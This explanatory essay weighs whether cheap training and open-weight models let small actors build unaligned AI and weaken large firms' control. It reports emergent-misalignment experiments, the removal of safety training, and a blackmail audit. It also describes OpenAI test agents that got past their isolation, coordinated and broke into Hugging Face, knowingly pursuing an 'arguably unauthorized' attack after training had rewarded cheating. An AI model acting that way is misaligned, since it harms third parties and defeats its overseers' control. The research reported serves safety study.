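# Cheap training, open-weight models and control over AI: can small actors build unaligned models, and does it weaken an oligopoly or cartel?

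## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) models like those behind ChatGPT are expensive to develop, and in the early 2020s only a few companies could afford to build the most capable ones. This has become less true because the cost of training a model of any given ability falls each year, and because some developers, including Meta in the United States and Moonshot AI in China, publish finished models for anyone to download. Some people conclude that small groups can now build powerful models that nobody has made safe, and that a few firms cannot keep control of AI. Others accept most of this but see it as a good thing.

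### How a developer makes a model

A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. During training, the developer runs examples through the network, and after each mistake the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does a little better next time. The largest models have trillions of weights, according to *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, an explainer by Jay Stanley (2025) for the American Civil Liberties Union. Once training ends, the weights hold everything the model has learned. They are stored as a computer file that can be copied like any other, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

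The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, describes the stages of training. The first, pretraining, usually costs the most. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns at this stage to predict the next word or fragment of a word. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it only continues whatever text it receives.

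Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, to change how the model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Safety training is a kind of fine-tuning in which the developer rewards the model for refusing requests such as one for help with a weapon, and penalises it for complying, until it refuses fairly reliably. This adjusts the same weights that pretraining set, not a separate component that the developer could lock, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further to change its behaviour again.

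The usual measure of a training run's size is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report* on the legal blog Inside Privacy. A single chip doing 10^15 operations a second would need about three thousand years to do that many. Legislators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and several laws set requirements for models trained with more than a stated number of FLOP.

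### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Claude is a closed model because Anthropic does not publish its weights. Customers use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download, run and alter its weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model in the world.

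"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a version for AI that requires the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, meet that definition. Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral do not, according to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) warns lawyers that there is no single accepted definition of "open" and that licences vary widely in what they permit.

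The weights matter most for the claim about small actors. Published code and data help people build a similar model from scratch, but people can use or change an existing model without them. A licence that forbids some uses does not prevent the model from running.

Closed models are still more capable than open ones. In October 2026 they held the top eight places on one widely used leaderboard, with open models a few months behind, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article.

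### Three ways to obtain a model

A person can train a model from scratch, modify one that someone else has released, or run a released model unchanged. The costs of these three routes differ by orders of magnitude, and much confusion comes from citing the cost of one to support a claim about another.

Training a model from scratch is the expensive route. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system this way at hundreds of millions of dollars. A model well behind the leaders costs less, and how much less is a large part of the dispute. Developers who train from scratch decide everything about the model, including whether to give it any safety training. Bengio and colleagues also note that developers can now spread a training run over separate data centres, so they depend less on one enormous site. Stanley quotes the commentator Nathan Labenz, who thinks a scattered but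 well-organised group "could probably potentially patch together the resources" to match recent frontier models (those among the most capable of their time). Labenz hedges this claim heavily, and it is best read as a guess about 2025.

Altering a released model can be very cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning its model DeepSeek-V3. That figure leaves out pretraining, but a person who downloads a model doesn't pay for pretraining either. For developers at the cutting edge, however, Stanley reports that the cost of everything after pretraining had climbed into the tens of millions of dollars. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, researchers have found it surprisingly easy to make a released model stop refusing requests, which is a different task from making it as good as the best closed model.

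Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make either of these routes cheaper. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who obtained highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Because the method requires a stronger model to copy, it spreads existing abilities faster than it creates new ones.

Running a released model unchanged costs only the computing power, though that can still be a real expense because models that reason at length before answering use more of it. The saving over a closed model can be large. The bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, as reported in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* An unchanged model keeps whatever safety training its developer gave it, but a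 downloaded copy comes without filters on queries, and nobody can revoke access to it. Anthropic, by contrast, screens queries to Claude for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and can shut an account.

### The two arguments

"Small actor" will mean a person, group or firm able to spend at most about $10 million on obtaining a model. The argument from access then goes:

1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls every year.
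2. So the funds needed for a capable model fall.
3. So small actors can build one.
4. Nothing makes them align it, that is, make it behave safely and as intended.
5. So unaligned models spread.

The argument from control needs a step that people usually leave unspoken, here the second:

6. Many people can build or download capable models.
7. People who can do that need not accept the prices, terms or pace that a few large firms prefer.
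8. So no few firms can set the prices, terms or pace of AI.

Premise 1 can be checked by comparing what developers paid in successive years for models of equal ability. Step 2 contains an ambiguity that is easy to miss, because "capable" may mean as good as the best model of 2023 or as good as the best model now. The price of matching the 2023 model can fall sharply while the price of matching the current best rises. Cheaper training also helps large firms, which can train better models on the same budget while small groups train their first. Steps 2 and 3 therefore depend on what level of ability $10 million can now buy and how far that level is behind the frontier.

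Step 3 may also claim more than the argument needs. If a small actor can download a good model and remove its safety training, the cost of training one from scratch hardly matters to the conclusion. The conclusion then depends on how much money and skill the removal takes, and how much of its ability the model keeps afterwards.

Premise 4 is about law and motive. It depends on whether any registration, licensing or testing laws apply to small actors, and whether such laws have changed who gets access where governments have tried them. States have kept some weapons scarce by controlling the materials, so it also matters whether AI has an equivalent of those materials. As for motive, "nothing makes them" is too strong, because a small firm that wants paying customers has its own reasons to sell a model that behaves well.

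The conclusion in line 5 depends on what "unaligned" means. People use the word for models that never had safety training, models that have lost it, models trained by their makers to do harm, and models that pursue goals nobody intended. The spread of models that never had safety training need not lead to models that pursue unintended goals. Unaligned models can also spread without causing harm, so what small actors have done with the models they already have is relevant evidence.

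Premise 6 follows from the evidence on cost and on released models, but the second argument depends mainly on premise 7. Premise 7 holds only if customers treat open-weight models as a fair substitute for closed ones, which has to be checked against market data. The answer may also differ between an oligopoly, where a few firms hold most of the supply but haven't necessarily agreed on anything, and a cartel, where competitors have agreed to limit how they compete. Someone also has to pay for the models that others download. If developers stopped releasing weights, the existing models would stay in circulation, but no newer ones would be added.

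One of the two conclusions can be true while the other is false. Suppose small actors can always build or alter a model as good as last year's frontier model, but never one as good as this year's. Unaligned models would then spread, as line 5 says, but line 8 would be false because a few firms would still set the pace at the frontier.

### Who fears the spread and who welcomes it

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher and software designer, made an early statement of the case in a July 2023 note, *Preventing AI proliferation seems hard*. He was wary of any answer to AI risk that gives a small number of organisations exclusive control, and he gave four reasons. First, such an arrangement seemed unstable because it was vulnerable to defection and mistakes. Second, steady advances in algorithms would keep lowering the barrier to training "indie models". Third, thieves break into valuable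 computer systems fairly often. Fourth, former employees of the large laboratories take what they know with them.

Only the second of these is the argument from access. The other three would hold even if training never became cheaper. All four are about whether exclusive control would last, not whether that would be bad. The list also leaves out developers giving their weights away on purpose, which most of the debate is now about.

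*Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, is a clear example of the fearful reading. It stresses that a release has "no undo button" and that one company can freely publish the kind of model another holds back as too dangerous. The think tank wants developers to release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable.

People who welcome the spread do so for different reasons. Stanley, writing as a civil libertarian, recalls that in 2022 and 2023 language models seemed likely to become centralised, secretive and very expensive, like nuclear power. By August 2025 he saw the ability to train them "spreading outward", and hoped that they might not become another centre of corporate power over individuals. His hope rested partly on a belief that ever larger pretraining runs had stopped yielding worthwhile improvements, but Bengio and colleagues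 found six months later that extra computing power in pretraining was still improving models. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger is government favouring one kind of model over another. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs one of the world's largest technology companies, objected in August 2026 to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power", in an essay covered by The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026).

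Positions hardened in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and some officials in Washington were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Microsoft, which hosts a copy, counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories make the argument from control and treat its conclusion as a benefit. They say that competition from open weights keeps the gains of AI from being "concentrated in a few hands", and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that developers cannot control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as capable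 as the attackers', and that many outside reviewers will find flaws that one company would miss.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a separate statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He considers open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will have more powerful models than the United States, a danger he says does not depend on whether anyone publishes weights. His second fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, together with models that have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may carry more risk here, because safeguards are hard to apply and a release cannot be undone. He argues that a ban on use by American businesses would not reduce this risk, because the dangerous users are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asks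 instead for no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

The signatories and Amodei agree that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and that nobody can take a release back. They disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to deploy.

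The signatories can cite an incident from the same month. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the work, so it used open models that it could run itself. The incident is decent evidence that defenders sometimes need open weights, and that keeping a model closed does not by itself contain it. It offers little evidence about biological viruses, because no software update protects their victims.

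The companies involved have financial interests at stake. Nvidia sells chips and gains from every additional model that needs them, while Anthropic sells access to a model that only it can supply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who see a risk of regulatory capture, meaning safety rules that end up protecting the largest firms from competitors. But financial interest only partly predicts who signed the letter, since Google and OpenAI also sell mostly closed models and both joined within days.

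## What an unaligned model is

People call four kinds of model "unaligned", and the term covers all four here: a model that never had safety training, a model whose safety training someone removed, a model trained to do harm, and a misaligned model, which pursues ends that neither its developer nor its user intended. They differ most in whether anyone wanted the model to behave as it does.

### Four kinds

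A model that has only been pretrained has had no safety training. Some developers then train it to follow instructions but add no safety training, because they want the model's abilities and haven't decided how it should respond to requests for help with crimes. Skipping safety training makes the model cheaper than an aligned one of equal ability, but the saving is modest because pretraining usually accounts for most of the cost. Most of the harm comes through users, since the model will draft a fraudulent email as readily as a job application. It may also produce abuse or dangerous advice unprompted, because its training text contains both.

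Someone who removes a model's safety training intends the result, even though the original developer usually doesn't, and pays only for the alteration. What a user can do with the altered model depends on how capable the original was, so an altered copy of a model close to the frontier is a greater worry than a weak model that a small group trained from scratch.

When a model is trained to do harm, its maker chooses the harmful behaviour, for example by fine-tuning a coding assistant to insert security holes into its users' programs. The user may be the victim. When a model has only had its safety training removed, the user decides what to use it for. Training for harm can be cheap if the aim is only to change how a model behaves, and a few thousand examples have been enough in experiments. But teaching a model a dangerous skill it lacks costs about as much as teaching it any other equally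 difficult skill.

Nobody sets out to build a misaligned model. A developer who wants to avoid building one has to spend extra, and no one can yet say how much would be enough. The possible harm is also the hardest to bound. Screening out bad users does not prevent a model from doing something no user requested, and a sufficiently capable model might act against its own developer.

A model can fit more than one of these labels. "Misaligned" describes how a model behaves, while the other three describe what someone did, or failed to do, in making it.

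### Hard cases

A raw pretrained model counts as unaligned because it never had safety training, though the label makes it sound more sinister than it is. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, measured how much probability different versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder assigned to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The raw version assigned far more than the safety-trained one. But a raw model also assigns probability to many harmless continuations, and a small amount of fine-tuning can change how often its answers are harmful. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a raw Qwen model on about 7,000 pieces of sound medical advice, with no training in refusal. Fewer than 1% of its answers to unrelated questions were then harmful, compared with 21% when they used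 the same amount of bad medical advice.

Hobbyists call a model that no longer refuses requests "uncensored". It is unaligned only in the sense that someone has removed the refusals its developer trained into it. If it does what its user asks, it is not misaligned, and one could fairly call it better aligned with that user than the original was. Whether the removal matters depends on who is using the model. Staff at Hugging Face, for example, had a good reason to want fewer refusals when commercial models refused to help them with attack logs.

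A model's maker can intend a behaviour without necessarily intending the damage it causes, as GPT-4chan shows. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racist abuse, and had bots post the output back to the board. GPT-J had no safety training for him to remove. GPT-4chan counts as a model trained to do harm because Kilcher trained it to produce abusive text and it did so. The classification can't depend on a maker's private motives, such as whether Kilcher wished anybody ill, because then nobody could apply it to a file found on the internet.

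Some Chinese models refuse to help with weapons and also refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. These models have safety training and behave as their developer, or their developer's government, intends, so they fit none of the four kinds. Many users would still object to calling them aligned, and they have a point, because the word doesn't specify whose intentions a model serves. A developer who went further and trained a model to feed its users propaganda while posing as a neutral source would have trained it to do harm, so safety training in the sense used here can serve bad ends. Retraining a censored model to answer questions about Tiananmen doesn't make it dangerous.

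The most difficult case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could attack software, using isolated computers and 898 exercises, 198 of which its models had never solved. Many copies of the model, which OpenAI calls agents, got stuck, found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions. In its recorded reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then noted that it might still yield the solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of the AI testing organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, likewise describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days.

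OpenAI had deliberately reduced the refusals that normally prevent the models from writing attack code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. So part of this case looks like the removal of safety training, and it is not a clear example of a fully safeguarded model going wrong. The reduced refusals explain why the agents would attack a practice target, but not why they chose a real company. OpenAI attributes that choice partly to cheating, which became more common in a training run that contributed to the main model and which the training then rewarded. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent. OpenAI intended the persistence and the attack skills but not the target, so the model was misaligned.

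### Misalignment by accident

OpenAI's model was highly capable and expensive to train. For small actors, the more relevant question is whether fine-tuning a downloaded model could accidentally make it misaligned. The main evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of flawed examples makes it behave badly on subjects the examples don't cover.

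Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what they would wish for. A separate model graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Drake and Eberstadt give the misalignment rates as roughly 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion weights. Some answers praised AI rule over humans, extremist politics or misogyny.

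Betley's team used two controls. One set of examples paired the same kind of request with secure code. The other kept the insecure code word for word but changed the request, so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Giordani reports that neither set produced the effect. The second control shows that flawed code alone is not enough. The effect seems to depend on the code deceiving the person who asked for it.

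Later work has repeated the result on other models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on Betley's data, and average alignment scores fell in all of them. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93 to 42 out of 100. Training on secure code, which served as the control, left the two OpenAI models unharmed but lowered one large Qwen model's score from 93 to 82, so some of the damage to that model came from fine-tuning itself.

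Small models respond differently, and their response depends heavily on the training data. Drake and Eberstadt found that Qwen models with 7 or 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time after training on insecure code. Training on bad medical advice raised the rate to about 24% in the model with 7 billion weights and 22% in the one with 32 billion, compared with about 1% for good medical advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also made small models from three families misaligned by training them on harmful examples about medicine, finance and sport.

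The training method also matters, and the cheaper one can produce more misalignment. Someone on a budget will usually choose low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small set of extra ones. Drake and Eberstadt ran LoRA on the largest of their Qwen models with a single chip, whereas adjusting all of its weights took eight powerful ones. After training on insecure code, models gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time with the smallest version of LoRA and 0.3% of the time with full training. They propose that a model with few weights to adjust cannot learn the narrow task separately, so it falls back on a villainous manner it learned in pretraining. This result covers only one family of models, and the OpenAI models in Costa and Vicente's experiment became misaligned even though all their weights were adjusted.

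In all of these experiments, researchers chose the bad examples deliberately. A small actor's accident would look more like an experiment in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site, using the lowest-voted answers for some models and the highest-voted for others. Both sets caused broad misalignment, but the low-voted answers caused more. A start-up building a chemistry tutor could easily train on the highest-voted answers and think it was being careful.

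Distillation can also make a model unaligned. Askin and colleagues made one model misaligned, then used it to teach another on harmless prompts. The student became misaligned too, even when it wrote all the training text itself and the teacher only scored its words. But both started as the same model, so the result may not apply to a firm that distils a rival's model into its own.

Researchers disagree about how much these results matter. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the measurements are fragile. When they regraded the same answers with different grading models and slightly different cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on two sets of harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes and 4.5% after training on text about excrement,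 about the rate that insecure code had produced in Qwen2.5-Coder. Many studies test with fewer than 50 questions. Zhang and colleagues added more than 1,400 everyday questions and found that models almost always looked worst on the original set, so the headline rates probably overstate how often an ordinary user would get misaligned answers.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. Giordani thinks that fine-tuning wears away the safety training and exposes the raw model, and points out that the raw and insecure-code versions of Qwen assign similar probabilities to the answer about killing humans. If so, an accident of this sort is safety training removed by mistake. But Drake and Eberstadt found that full fine-tuning moved a model just as far back towards its raw state without making its answers misaligned. They also identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies the villainous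 answers, and suppressing it in a model trained on bad medical advice cut the rate of such answers from 21% to 10%. Their evidence is better because they intervened on the pattern instead of only observing it, though it leaves about half of the effect unexplained.

These experiments support the claim that a small actor can unintentionally turn a well-behaved model into one that sometimes gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They don't show a model pursuing a goal, because they are based on single answers to questions, and an answer about wanting power is weak evidence of a lasting tendency to seek it. The problem also seems easy to fix once someone notices it. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models on good examples, and in most cases the rate of harmful answers fell to nearly zero, even when the examples came from a different task than the one that had caused the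 problem.

### Does anything make small actors align their models?

Premise 4 is that nothing makes small actors align what they build. Leaving the law aside, the argument for it is that alignment takes money and skill. Someone has to collect examples, run the training, test the result and know what to test for. A group with $10 million that wants to impress people with its model's abilities has a strong reason to spend the money on those abilities instead.

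Paying customers probably give most small firms that sell to other businesses a reason to build models that behave well. A bank won't put a chatbot in front of its clients if one answer in twenty is abusive. But customers reward only what they can see and what affects them. A seller of fraudulent emails wants a model that writes them reliably. And a buyer who compares models on ability alone may miss the problem. Costa and Vicente found that the insecure-code training sharply lowered models' alignment scores, but they detected no loss on a test of general knowledge, though with only 228 questions the test could have missed a drop of a few points. Hobbyists and criminals who build models for their own use have no customers to please.

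The cost argument is also weaker for anyone who starts from a released model. Most such models already have safety training, which costs nothing to keep unless later fine-tuning damages it. For a small firm acting in good faith, then, a more accurate premise is that nothing makes the firm check for that damage. Checking is much cheaper than aligning a model from scratch, but a firm that has never heard of emergent misalignment won't think to test a chemistry tutor on unrelated subjects such as world domination.

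### Large developers have the same problem

The argument from access depends on large developers being able to align their models. Scott Alexander denies that they can in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. "Currently nobody knows how to align AI", he writes, so it makes little sense to picture hobbyists ruining something that the big companies have under control. He is neutral on whether governments should restrict open weights, but expects them to do so after the first serious attack.

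His point applies only to misaligned models. Large developers know how to give a model safety training, and they can decline to remove it or to train a model for harm. The models' refusals are imperfect, but a refusal that works nine times in ten still stops many people, and Alexander accepts this. Keeping a model with a large firm therefore matters much more for misuse than for misalignment, because even if only five companies trained AI, there would still be misaligned models, and they would be the most capable ones.

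The events of the summer support his view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. These companies have the customers, money and specialist staff that small actors supposedly lack.

"Nobody knows how" may still be too sweeping, since some developers seem to do better than others. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) put several models into a fictional scenario in which they could resort to blackmail. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did so in 98% of runs, GPT-4o in 13% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Kimi K3's rate was 4% with reasoning and its host's filter on, and 22% to 26% without either. This is one person's audit of a contrived scenario, and Kimi K3 often remarked that it was being tested, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a gap between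 0% and 98% is hard to dismiss entirely, and it suggests that how well a downloaded, unmodified model behaves may depend on who made it.

Alexander's second argument applies if large firms do solve the problem. He says closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, so aligned closed models would have six months to warn people about dangerous open ones and help prepare defences. This depends on the lead lasting and on someone using the time well.

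His argument overlooks an advantage of large firms, that they can withdraw a model whose weights they never published. After the break-in, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed further training runs. This helps only once the firm notices what its models are doing. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using the improvised message board, but the company did not connect its models with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July.

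## What it costs to train a model, and for whom the cost is falling

The argument from access assumes that training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. The evidence for this is strong, although estimates of how fast costs fall differ enormously. It is less clear that this puts capable models within reach of small actors, because published training costs usually cover only part of what a developer spends, and large developers benefit from the same improvements.

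### The cost of one training run

Two numbers give a good estimate of the compute a training run needs: how many weights the model uses and how much text it reads. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about another 4 FLOP per weight. So:

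training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

The word "active" is there because many recent models are mixtures of experts. These models contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few, so most of their weights are not used for any given token.

DeepSeek published enough figures to estimate the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per active weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

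The cost in money is the number of chip-hours times the hourly price. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and the fine-tuning that came after took 5,000, which is where the $10,000 mentioned earlier comes from. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

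2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Dividing the compute by the pretraining hours shows that each chip did about 340 trillion useful operations a second, so a dollar bought about 6 × 10^17 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a level the largest runs probably passed in 2025, would cost about $160 million in chip time.

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are credible, though some people doubted that the model could have been so cheap. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies its own version of the formula to V3 and gets 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Its dollar estimate is only about half of DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper chips.

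The formula also explains why V3 looks so cheap next to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that the Llama model took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, about eleven times as many as V3, on better chips, and performed no better. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for each token, about eleven times V3's 37 billion, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. So nearly all of the difference in chip-hours comes from V3 using fewer weights per token.

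### What the published figure omits

The $5.576 million covers one successful run. DeepSeek notes in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and the experiments that settled the model's architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the work of collecting and cleaning trillions of tokens of text. DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier copy of V3, but a less fortunate developer would also have to pay for failed runs. The figure assumes that the chips were rented at $2 an hour, but DeepSeek trained on its own cluster, and 2,048 chips at tens of thousands of dollars each cost tens of millions to buy.

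Experiments and the generation of training data can together easily double the cost of training a model, according to *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft hosted on Hugging Face. The draft cites an analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, which found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

The assumed hourly rental price of a GPU matters just as much. The same draft puts the cost of DeepSeek-V3.2, a successor to V3 that took about 3 million H800 hours in all, at $12 million, which implies $4 an hour. At that rate, V3 would have cost $11 million, just over the limit for a small actor.

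DeepSeek later published the cost of turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor, took 101,000 chip-hours, creating examples for fine-tuning took 5,000, and training R1 itself took 41,000. At $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000. The figure leaves out V3's pretraining and earlier trials on a smaller model with 30 billion weights. Reproducing R1 from scratch would cost about $5.9 million for someone who already knew exactly what to do.

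Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, compares a figure of under $6 million for R1 with Dario Amodei's April 2024 forecast that the largest training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan calls the thousandfold gap a "structural refutation" of the idea that leading models are expensive. But R1 competed with OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, so R1's cost is weak evidence of what a leading model costs in 2026. Llama 3.1 is a fairer comparison, and R1 cost about a tenth as much.

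Other developers have also published the chip-hours they used, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collects some of these figures. The table prices them and the figures above at DeepSeek's rate of $2 per chip-hour, though newer chips often rent for more.

| Model and developer | What the figure covers | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Training from nothing | 30.84 million | $62 million |
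| Apertus-70B (Swiss public institutions) | Training from nothing | About 6 million | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Training from nothing | 2.788 million | $5.6 million |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Training from nothing | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| MiniMax-M1 (MiniMax) | Last stage only | 258,000 | $0.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Further training of V3 | 147,000 | $0.3 million |

MiniMax's half a million dollars paid only for three weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. It did not cover the earlier stage, when MiniMax took an existing model and continued its pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens.

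### How fast the cost falls

Training a model to a fixed level of ability gets cheaper for two reasons. Chips do more operations per dollar, and better methods and data reduce the number of operations needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips improve by about 1.3x a year and methods by about 3x, which together cut the cost almost fourfold each year.

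Actual prices are roughly consistent with this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly 4x a year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3x a year.

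*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of yearly progress from better methods. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under 3x a year. Amodei guessed about 4x in 2025, and a study of the prices of open models gave about 3x after allowing for cheaper hardware.

More recent work has produced higher numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then assumed that ability depends on training compute in this way:

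ability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, chosen because Meta trained the models within each family by the same recipe but with different amounts of compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

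The estimated gain from better methods depends heavily on k, the measure of returns to compute. If extra compute helps less than Ho and colleagues think, better methods must explain more of the progress. They estimate a gain of 4x a year using the Llama 2 family and 20x using the Llama 3.1 family, with a full uncertainty range of 1x to 50x. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to discard it.

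The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The post estimates how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability is falling, which is the quantity that matters for small actors. MIRI's summary gives a median of 16x a year. The researcher expected about 20x for the coming year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2x and 200x.

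If a model costs $100 million today, the time until it costs less is the logarithm of the total fall divided by the logarithm of the yearly fall. Ignoring cheaper chips, the estimates imply:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | $100 million to $10 million | $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 16x | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60x | 7 months | 1.7 years |

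The figures of 16x and above are probably too high. Readers of the MIRI post objected that newer developers train more deliberately for well-known tests, and that test questions leak into training text over time. Newer models also tend to reason at length, which moves some of the cost from training to use. These objections apply to the post's comparison of test scores, but not to its second analysis, which covers only pretraining.

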